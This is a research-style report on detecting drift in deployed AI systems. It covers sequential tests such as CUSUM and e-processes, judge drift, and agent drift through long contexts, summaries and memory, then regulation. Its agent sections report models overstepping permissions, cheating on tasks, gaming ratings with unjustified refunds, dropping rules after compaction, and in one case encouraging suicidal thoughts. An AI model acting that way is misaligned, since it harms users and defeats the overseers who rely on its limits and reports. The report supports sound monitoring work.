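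*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that an average run length can be misleading, since false alarms may cluster early on. For example, a monitor that has a 50% chance of a false alarm at the start, and otherwise runs for 20,000 cases before raising one, has an average run length of 10,000 cases, but few firms would keep it. The paper therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by any given time.

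### The cumulative sum rule

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and remains a standard way to detect a small, lasting change. Suppose a service normally fails on 2% of requests, and the firm wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate (0.04/0.02), and a success is slightly less likely (0.96/0.98). Multiplying these ratios over a run of requests gives a measure of how much better the higher rate explains the results. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each request gets a score:

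- failure: ln(0.04/0.02) = ln 2 ≈ +0.693
- success: ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.0206

Nobody knows when a change might have begun, so the rule uses whichever starting point gives the highest total. In practice this means never letting the total fall below zero, because once it is negative, a fresh start would give a higher one. If Wₙ is the total after request n,

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score of request n)

and the alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold.

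Each failure adds about 0.693 to the total and each success subtracts about 0.0206, so it takes about 34 successes to cancel out one failure. At a 2% failure rate there are 49 successes for every failure, so the total keeps returning to zero. At 4% there are only 24, so every 25 requests add about 0.693 − 24 × 0.0206 = 0.198 to the total, or 0.00793 per request. With a threshold of ln 10,000, which is 9.21, the alarm comes after roughly 9.21/0.00793 ≈ 1,160 requests. By then the service has failed about 46 times, 23 more than it would have at 2%. If every request failed, the alarm would come after 14 requests.

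*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) derives a guarantee that false alarms come on average at least e^threshold requests apart, which here is 10,000 requests. A firm that handles 1,000 requests a day would therefore have a false alarm at most once every ten days on average, and would detect the rise in just over a day.

The guarantee is very conservative in this example, as a closer approximation puts the average gap between false alarms near two million requests. If the firm could accept one false alarm per 10,000 requests, it could lower the threshold to about 4 and catch the change after about 400 requests. Simulating the monitor before choosing a threshold is therefore worthwhile.

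Smaller changes take longer to detect. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses CUSUM to monitor companies that host open models, with each company's accuracy at approval as the baseline. The paper finds that the detection delay varies with the inverse square of the drop in accuracy, so a drop half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

### Unknown rates and correlated requests

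CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average run length if the firm knows the rates before and after the change and the requests are independent. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of known distributions "extremely oversimplified" in practice.

If the failure rate in the example rises to only 3%, the delay is about 4,500 requests. Below about 2.9%, successes cancel out failures faster than failures accumulate, so only an unusual cluster of failures can trigger the alarm. A rise to 2.5% would go unnoticed for about 37,000 requests on average. To catch a rise that small sooner, a firm has to set the rule for it, or run several versions of the rule at once and allow for the extra false alarms.

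A wrong estimate of the old rate causes the opposite problem. A firm that counts 20 failures in 1,000 requests estimates a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%. If the true rate was 3% all along, the first false alarm would come after about 4,500 requests instead of two million.

Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012), in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, describe a method that doesn't require the failure rate before or after a change. After each request, it splits the record at every possible point, compares the failure rates before and after each split, and keeps the strongest difference. They set the thresholds by simulating a million streams. When they aimed for an average run length of 500, the actual figure was 500 to 640 for most failure rates, and about 1,000 when only 1% of requests failed. They found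 that the method performed comparably to a CUSUM rule given both rates.

Correlated requests are harder to handle. If one customer's software retries a failing request 14 times, the failures will trigger the alarm in the example, although only one thing has gone wrong. Correlation is normal in a language model's traffic. Xie (2026) explains in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that earlier answers become part of later prompts, users adapt to what they have read, and documents and tools feed into several steps. The firm could count each conversation once instead of counting every request, or set its threshold using real traffic from a period when it knows the system was working well.

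### Tests that allow continuous checking

Anytime-valid tests keep their error rate however often someone checks the results. One kind uses a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the intervals have to be wider.

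An e-process works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with £1 of imaginary money and bets on each case. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount never exceeds £1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most 1/20. A monitor that raises an alarm at £20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every case.

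The ratios from the CUSUM example can serve as the bets. Each failure doubles the money and each success multiplies it by 0.96/0.98. At a failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. At 4% the money tends to grow and reaches £20 after about 380 requests.

That delay assumes the rate was 4% from the start. If the service first ran normally for 10,000 requests, the monitor would lose almost all its money and then need about 8,400 more requests to recover and reach £20. Better betting strategies reduce the losses. *E-detectors* (2022) solves the problem by starting a new e-process at every case and combining them. A monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee can no longer limit the chance of ever having one. It instead sets a minimum for the average run length before a false alarm.

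A conformal martingale applies the betting method to almost any data. It scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of a forecasting error, and ranks the score among earlier ones. A score higher than 99% of earlier ones gets a p-value of about 0.01. When nothing has changed, all p-values are equally likely, so the monitor bets that small ones will turn up more often than that. One common bet multiplies the money by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a p-value of 0.5.

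The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source meet this condition, but hourly temperatures don't, because a warm hour usually follows another warm hour.

### Alarms for harmful changes

A conformal martingale can react to any shift, including a harmless one. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a monitor that raises an alarm only when the system's error rate has risen by more than the firm can tolerate. It has four steps:

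1. Measure the error rate on labelled data before release and calculate an upper confidence bound on it.
2. Add the largest rise the firm will tolerate.
3. As new labels arrive, use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since release.
4. Raise an alarm if that lower bound exceeds the total from step 2.

Suppose the email system gets 10% of 1,000 test emails wrong, and the upper bound on its error rate is 12.5%. If the firm tolerates a rise of five points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound on the new error rate passes 17.5%. The firm can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%, even if it checks after every label.

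Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a model that recognises handwritten digits. They fed it altered images in batches of 50 and looked for a rise of ten percentage points in the error rate. Only moving the digits within the image consistently increased errors that much, although to a person it looked like the mildest change. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise the alarm. In a test on photographs, which used a different measure of error, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful.

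Besides needing labels, the method is slow to detect later changes because it averages over the whole period since release. If the email system got 10% of 10,000 emails wrong and then started getting 30% wrong, its average error rate would take another 6,000 emails to reach 17.5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses the same problem with a method for changes that begin partway through a stream. On average, this method detects a change sooner when the change does more harm.

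### Monitoring language models with few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate a deployed model's error rate by combining a few human labels with many from another model. Suppose the error rate on a large batch is 12% based on the other model's labels. On a small batch that people have also labelled, it is 11% based on the other model's labels and 14% based on the human labels. The monitor adds the three-point difference and estimates the error rate on the large batch at 15%. The method therefore doesn't require the other model to be accurate, although a better one makes the estimate more precise.

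One test used a small question-answering language model, with one human-labelled case and 15 others at each step. From step 200, the test included questions that the model could not answer correctly, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the human labels. When the labels came from GPT-4.1, the strongest model tested, the alarm came at about step 450. These gains are modest, and most of the delay remained even though the experiments typically allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

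*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses "anchors", fixed answers that people have already scored, to tell whether an AI judge has changed or the product has got worse. The current judge scores a randomly chosen anchor after every five ordinary cases, and an e-process tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. A decline in the product can't affect that gap, because the anchors never change.

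Li ran this experiment 60 times on each of two datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 cases, and the judge changed after the 300th. Li compared the e-process with a rolling test at the 5% level, which Li describes as standard industry practice. When nothing changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the answers and 67% on the summaries, while the e-process did so in 3% of runs on the answers.

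One change replaced the judge with a different, slightly more generous Gemini model. The e-process detected this in 97% of runs on the answers and 83% on the summaries. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, also kept false alarms rare, but it detected the change in only 8% of runs on the answers and 40% on the summaries. The e-process typically took about 500 cases to detect the new judge. With 50 anchors instead of 200, and one check every 20 cases, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

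After an alarm about the product, the monitor waits to see whether the anchors trigger one too before it attributes the problem to the product or the judge. Li also gave the judge stricter instructions, which lowered its scores. The monitor wrongly attributed this drop to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the answers when it waited 50 cases, and in 10 when it waited 300.

In another of Li's experiments, the quality of answers fell slightly on only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when the stronger of two judges checked 30% of cases. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it, each with a higher threshold to keep the overall false alarm rate down.

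Developers also use these rules to watch individual tasks. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer. When it replaced CUSUM with an anytime-valid test, the monitor raised false alarms on 9.7% of successful tasks, just under its 10% limit. It raised alarms earlier than with CUSUM but caught fewer failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to records of agents' activity and found that the monitor needed recalibration for each deployment.

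### When real data break the guarantee

The monitor picks Li's anchors at random, so one customer's repeated requests or a busy Monday can't make them correlated, as they can with live traffic. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows what can happen without that protection. Han and Qu used a conformal martingale to monitor forecasting errors in five real data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. At the 5% level, at most about seven of 135 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised alarms. On artificial data that met the test's assumptions, the same software raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs.

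The real streams may have contained real shifts, so some of these alarms may have been correct. But when the monitor tracked a forecasting system that kept adjusting itself to recent results, it also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data with no drift. The adjustments alone broke the assumption. E-detectors, which depend on the same assumption, also raised alarms in all 135 original runs.

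Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor on data known to be free of drift. This null test of the alarm rule should run for as long as the monitor will run in service. A firm without such data can at least count the alarms during a period it has checked for drift by other means. If there are far more alarms than the guarantee allows, the firm should treat the guarantee as void and set the threshold from that period instead.

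### Fixed and rolling baselines

Every alarm rule needs a baseline of earlier measurements. A fixed baseline comes from one period, such as the month after release. A rolling baseline moves forward with time, so the monitor compares this week with, say, the previous four.

A rolling baseline can hide slow drift. Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests a week and its failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points every week, from 2% to 7.2% over a year. Each week's rate is 0.25 points above the average of the previous four weeks, but chance typically moves the weekly rate by about half a point or more, so the drift would probably never stand out in a rolling comparison. The CUSUM rule above, with its baseline fixed at 2%, would typically raise an alarm by about week 14, when the rate was 3.4%.

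A monitor with a fixed baseline can raise an alarm at every legitimate change. When the email firm approved the "when in doubt" instruction, flags rose from 260 to 350 per 1,000 emails. A monitor that compares flags with the old rate will keep raising alarms until someone resets the baseline. With a four-week rolling baseline, the alarms would stop within a month, but they would also stop if a fault had caused the rise and nobody had investigated it.

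*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compares fixed and moving alarm limits in a simulated group of five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The right answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The researchers reduced the group's behaviour to one number at each step and raised an alarm when it moved too far from its earlier average. The monitor repeatedly flagged ordinary learning when the limits were fixed early on, but rarely raised an alarm when they were based on the previous 200 steps.

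A proof under simplifying assumptions shows that a rolling monitor can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until its window has filled with data from after the shift. From then on, it raises alarms no more often than if nothing had happened. A sufficiently slow change, even a deliberate one, can also stay within the rolling limits. Switching to CUSUM doesn't remove the problem if its baseline also rolls forward.

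Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every harmful change, but this remains unproved. Their simulation was simple, and they calculated each step's number using data from later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

A firm can use rolling baselines for traffic measures that change with the seasons, such as the number and length of emails, and fixed baselines for measures with a lasting standard, such as accuracy on a probe set. When a legitimate change makes a fixed baseline out of date, the firm can set a new one, but it should also keep comparing results with the original. Otherwise, five updates that each lower accuracy by one point could all pass, leaving the system five points worse.

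## How do agents drift during long tasks and through memory?

An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as searching files, running code or sending email. After each action, the software adds the result to the agent's context, which is the text the model receives before it chooses the next action. By its two-hundredth step, an agent is working from very different text than it had at the start, even if nobody has changed its parameters, instructions or permissions.

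As before, let c be the recorded configuration, x an input and r the system's response, which here is an action. Let h be the history of the task so far, and m the memories and documents the agent retrieves. The chance of a particular action is then

P(r | x, c, h, m)

Change control can keep c fixed, but h and m change as the agent works. A long history can crowd out early instructions, or contain actions that the model then copies. Memories carry over from one task to the next, and other people can edit the documents the agent reads.

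### Goal drift

Goal drift is a departure over time from the objective that people gave an agent. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then argued for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to switch. The score compares this run with a baseline run without pressure:

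goal drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline run − the same share under pressure

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought stocks that conflicted with the emissions goal in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history. Agents more often failed to sell conflicting stocks they already held than bought new ones.

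Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift because they copy patterns from their own earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. The length of the history does not seem to have been the main cause. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, most drift scores fell sharply. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. An agent that copies gibberish also scores as drifting because it buys nothing, but buying nothing is different from adopting another goal.

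*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The team then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and in the harder goal-switching test only GPT-5.1 did.

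This matters for any firm that lets a cheap model start a task and a stronger one finish it. But the takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, and most models recovered much better in a second simulation, where they ranked emergency department patients. Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only with explicit instructions that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

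### When a summary drops the rules

When a long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, the software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without that rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on rules such as "never send email outside the company". No model broke a rule while it was visible. After one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. In one comparison, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

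The summaries in these tests were deliberately short. When Chen raised the limit from 15 words to 300, the violation rate fell from 28% to 7%. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user instruction, but didn't raise it when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents stayed within their limits when the summary kept the constraints, but lost control in 87% of cases when it omitted them. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) reviews research reporting that summaries can also add permissions nobody gave, and that these false approvals have led to unauthorised actions.

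The loss accumulates because each summary builds on the last. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7, although the software's instructions explicitly requested constraints that should persist. The agents began cheating before the first summary, so the lost rules do not explain why they started.

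In 44 real coding sessions, summaries of the conversation dropped 6% of users' requirements for what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to see what it is building, but an instruction like "don't touch the payments code" may exist only in the conversation. Across the study's benchmarks, summarizing earlier made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a monitor that tracks only task success could miss the lost instructions.

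### Memory from earlier tasks

Some agents save lessons from finished tasks and retrieve the relevant ones later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents build memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests. To test whether longer prompts alone would change the agents' behaviour, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length. The table shows the share of harmful web requests that agents carried out.

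| Model | Before | With memories | With equally long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

A rise as small as Claude's could be chance, but harmful behaviour also increased in all seven models in a related test with a different memory system. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories, which mostly record how to complete tasks and rarely when to refuse them. In simulated household tasks, no model returned to its original level of safety as memories accumulated. Adding examples of refusals reduced harmful actions but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

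Memory can also cause a sudden change. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it was treating refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped. In another test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after it had saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming. Telling it to treat memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

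Shao and colleagues also let agents write tools for one task and reuse them in a second, more sensitive one. The second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was insecure from the start or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Repeated use can also entrench a poor method. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a convoluted workaround for a simple request and keeps using it.

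Even irrelevant memories can affect an agent's work. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, compared agents with no memories, neutral memories and memories that revealed a personal trait, such as impatience. In one scenario, a memory that the user skimmed novels led an agent to choose "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive" before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, the trait memories worsened 38% to 83% of the important tool settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral ones. These are worst-case figures, because the team refined the 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible.

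### Persona drift in conversations

A model can also drift away from its usual character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Assistant Axis* using the internal activations of three open models. As in trait-space monitoring, they took the difference between average activations, comparing a model's answers as an ordinary assistant with its answers in 275 other roles, from consultant to ghost. A low reading along this "assistant axis" means the model is behaving less like an assistant.

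They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed in the normal range during coding and writing but fell considerably in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The latest user message predicted the next reading much better than it predicted the change from the previous reading, so the subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. In a separate test, models further from the assistant end gave more harmful answers to a follow-up question, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and some non-assistant characters were harmless.

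Lu and colleagues also stopped the reading from falling below a normal minimum. In two models, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Customers of a closed model cannot use this method.

### Why permissions do not settle the matter

Access control checks whether an account may take an action, not whether the action suits the current task. Suppose the email firm permits an agent to issue refunds of up to £50 but instructs it to refund only lost parcels. If a summary leaves out the instruction, the agent may refund everyone who complains. The access log will show valid credentials and permitted payments.

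Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of overreach on 648 tasks, with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra detail even though the contact record it already had was enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57% of runs and completed 92% of its tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B overstepped in 17% and completed 63%. More capable models generally overstepped more, partly because weaker ones did less overall.

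The tasks deliberately included tempting shortcuts, so these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the task without overstepping, so most tasks didn't require it. Cao and colleagues call the behaviour "authorization drift", but much of it is a steady tendency. Once the three models with the highest rates had overstepped on a task, they did so in 83% to 86% of repeated runs of it. A monitor that looks only for change would not flag a model that had always behaved this way.

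In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their own agents had taken actions nobody intended. Tight permissions still limit the damage. If the refund agent issues 200 unjustified refunds of £40 each day, those refunds cost £8,000 a day. A daily limit of £2,000 would cut that by three quarters, and the refused payments would alert staff. An agent without access to the manager's mailbox cannot search it, whatever its context contains.

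### Measuring an agent over time

One approach is to score the agent against its original goal at set intervals. Menon and colleagues calculated the state of the investment fund at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

With 70% of the budget in line with the goal and 30% against it, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. This score returns to zero if the agent corrects itself, so unlike a running total, it shows recovery as well as drift. For the refund agent, staff could check every fiftieth refund against the original instruction.

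Another measure is the mix of tools. Suppose an agent's first 100 calls are 60 searches, 30 file reads and 10 emails, and a later 100 are 40, 30 and 30. If nothing had changed, the best estimate for each period would be 50, 30 and 20. A chi-squared test adds up the squared differences from these figures, each divided by the expected count:

10²/50 + 0²/30 + 10²/20 + 10²/50 + 0²/30 + 10²/20 = 14

If calls were independent, chance would produce a value this high less than once in 1,000 comparisons. But calls within a task are not independent, and an agent naturally searches first and writes later, so it is better to compare the same stage of similar tasks. The index in *Agent Drift* includes this test, along with changes in the order of tool calls and in their settings. Settings matter because an agent can switch from "comprehensive" to "quick" validation while still using the same tool.

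The most informative comparison is with a fresh session on the same task:

1. Pause the agent and copy its files into a test environment where actions have no real effect.
2. Give a fresh session the original instructions and the same files, but none of the earlier conversation or memories.
3. Ask the copied session and the fresh one to continue, several times each, and score what they do.
4. Compare two sets of fresh sessions as a null test.
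5. If the long-running session differs from the fresh ones by more than they differ from each other, remove its memories or its history separately to find the source.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a simpler version, comparing unsafe answers with and without accumulated memories. Also testing with neutral text of the same length in place of the memories helps separate the effect of their content from the effect of a longer prompt.

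The main drawback is the number of runs needed. If fresh sessions break a rule 5% of the time and long ones 15%, the sample-size formula for comparing two versions of a model requires about 140 runs of each kind of session. These runs should come from many separate long tasks, not from restarts of one saved session.

### Drift or sensible adaptation?

A change in an agent's responses may be what people want. If a customer corrects an address halfway through a task, the agent should stop using the old one. In the goal-switching tests, the agents that failed kept acting as they had before the switch.

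Whether a change counts as drift also depends on whose goal it is measured against. In the emergency-department simulation, the instructions put insured patients first, so an agent that moved the sickest patients to the front was scored as drifting, though many doctors would call that an improvement.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in programming. They gave agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed instruction in all ten runs to add security checks. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely drifted from security to speed or from privacy to usefulness, but Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes abandoned a privacy rule.

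An experienced programmer might also question an instruction to skip security checks. But the agents could not confirm who wrote the comments, and anyone able to edit the code could have planted a false warning. Saebo and colleagues also suspect that some violations without such comments were mistakes, because an AI judge found no sign that the agent had planned them.

A firm can investigate why an agent's behaviour changed by giving a fresh session the new information but no record of the agent's earlier actions. If the fresh session behaves as the agent did before the information arrived, the agent's history probably caused the change. If it behaves as the agent does now, the new information is a more likely cause, and staff still have to decide whether the agent should have acted on it.

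## How can drift monitoring and change control be combined?

Change control records what people altered, and drift monitoring shows whether results have changed. To trace a bad result to its cause, staff need both kinds of information about the same response. Official bodies have begun to ask for parts of this, but several of their rules apply only when someone plans a change, so they don't cover a system that gets worse without being modified.

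### NIST's survey and draft overlay

Rao and colleagues based NIST's report on monitoring on 87 papers and three workshops, which more than 200 people attended. They list detecting drift as a barrier and setting baselines and thresholds as a gap, or neglected area. Participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction, and one found it unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. The report covers change that happens without anyone modifying the system, but it lists problems and imposes no duties.

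NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue of safeguards to AI. In January, it released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants or forecasts when machines will fail (NIST, 2026). The baseline configuration would include model architectures, machine-learning libraries and data pipelines. Impact analysis would cover a model's behaviour as well as security and privacy, because even minor configuration changes could alter that behaviour significantly. If NIST takes the same approach to language models, the email firm would have to consider the extra false alarms from the "when in doubt" line before approving it.

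The outline does little to address changes in a system's behaviour that occur when no one has modified the system. It treats activity outside a model's normal limits mainly as a possible sign of attack. It also suggests periodic reviews against quality metrics, which might reveal drift, but it presents those metrics as benchmarks for resisting attacks.

NIST had planned a full public draft by the end of June 2026. In October it renamed the project because a presidential order had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After the change, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. NIST plans to release overlays for generative AI and agents later, and aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

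### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or education, and fall especially on providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. The Act has separate rules for monitoring and modification.

Under the monitoring rule, a provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance throughout the system's lifetime and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. This applies even if the system has not been modified. For example, if a CV-screening tool becomes less accurate because applicants have started writing their CVs with AI, the provider is supposed to find out.

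A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* quotes the definition, which covers a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the system's intended purpose can also count. The rule doesn't cover the CV example, because nobody has changed the tool. It is less clear whether the memories an agent stores in use could add up to one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on the rule. A voluntary template for monitoring is also planned, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

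An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The law firm describes the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act. The monitoring rule is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it is meant to check compliance with Chapter III requirements that do not apply yet, so it may have little practical effect until they do.

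### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many changes to a medical device before the maker can sell the new version. The maker of an AI device can ask for permission in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one.

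For example, the maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release a new version only if it finds at least as many fractures in a fixed set of X-rays. The plan covers changes that the maker intends. It could speed up the response to drift, but only after someone detects the drift. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect drift and respond to it. That request covers changes in performance that occur without anyone modifying the device, but it set no requirements.

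### Banks

US bank regulators address drift in unmodified models more directly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes monitoring as checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. A credit model that gets worse in a recession would therefore need attention even if nobody had modified it. Banks should also monitor models they buy, although they may never see the code.

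The guidance is not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) published a framework, also non-binding, that its bank examiners can use for those systems. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework's section on monitoring suggests that banks set thresholds to suit a system's expected variability and rate of change, and watch for rare events that could cause serious harm as well as for changes in average performance. Monitoring of this kind could reveal changes that occur without any modification to the system.

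### A record for every response

To connect a change in results with a change in configuration, a firm can store a short record with each response. It would include:

- the time and an identifier for the request
- the model name and version that the supplier reports
- hashes of the instructions and settings
- the versions of any documents and memories that the system retrieved
- the versions of the tools and serving software

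Suppose the email firm switches to new instructions partway through a day. The old version flagged 156 of 600 emails (26%), and the new one flagged 140 of 400 (35%). The overall rate for the day is just under 30%, which might not look unusual. Grouping the records by version shows a gap of nine percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time.

Participants in NIST's workshops said logging across separate systems is difficult. If every part of the system copies the request's identifier into its own log, staff can match the entries later. But staff still can't prove from the logs which model a supplier ran, because the supplier may redirect requests, as Together AI did with an old Mistral model. The firm should therefore store the results of its regular probe tests with the logs.

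### Testing before and after each change

Before the board approves a change, staff can run the old and new configurations on the same probe set and write the expected effect into the change request. For the "when in doubt" line, they would forecast 350 flags per 1,000 emails, up from 260, and estimate how many of the extra flags would be correct. The board can then decide whether the extra catches are worth the extra false alarms.

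After release, the monitor compares live results with that forecast. If the system flags 420 of the first 1,000 emails, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because it typically moves the count by only about 15. Either the probe set did not resemble real emails, or something else changed at the same time. The forecast also becomes the monitor's new baseline.

The firm should also run these tests after relevant events that never appear in its own change log, such as a supplier's announcement or an update to a data feed. NIST's draft overlay suggests repeating vulnerability scans after significant changes to a model or its data pipeline, and behavioural tests could follow the same schedule.

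Some fixes are too urgent for full testing. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

### Releasing a change gradually

A firm can first run a new version in shadow mode, where the new version processes real emails but nobody acts on its answers. Because the current and new versions receive the same emails, staff can compare their answers one by one. Shadow mode works less well for agents, whose actions affect the inputs they receive next.

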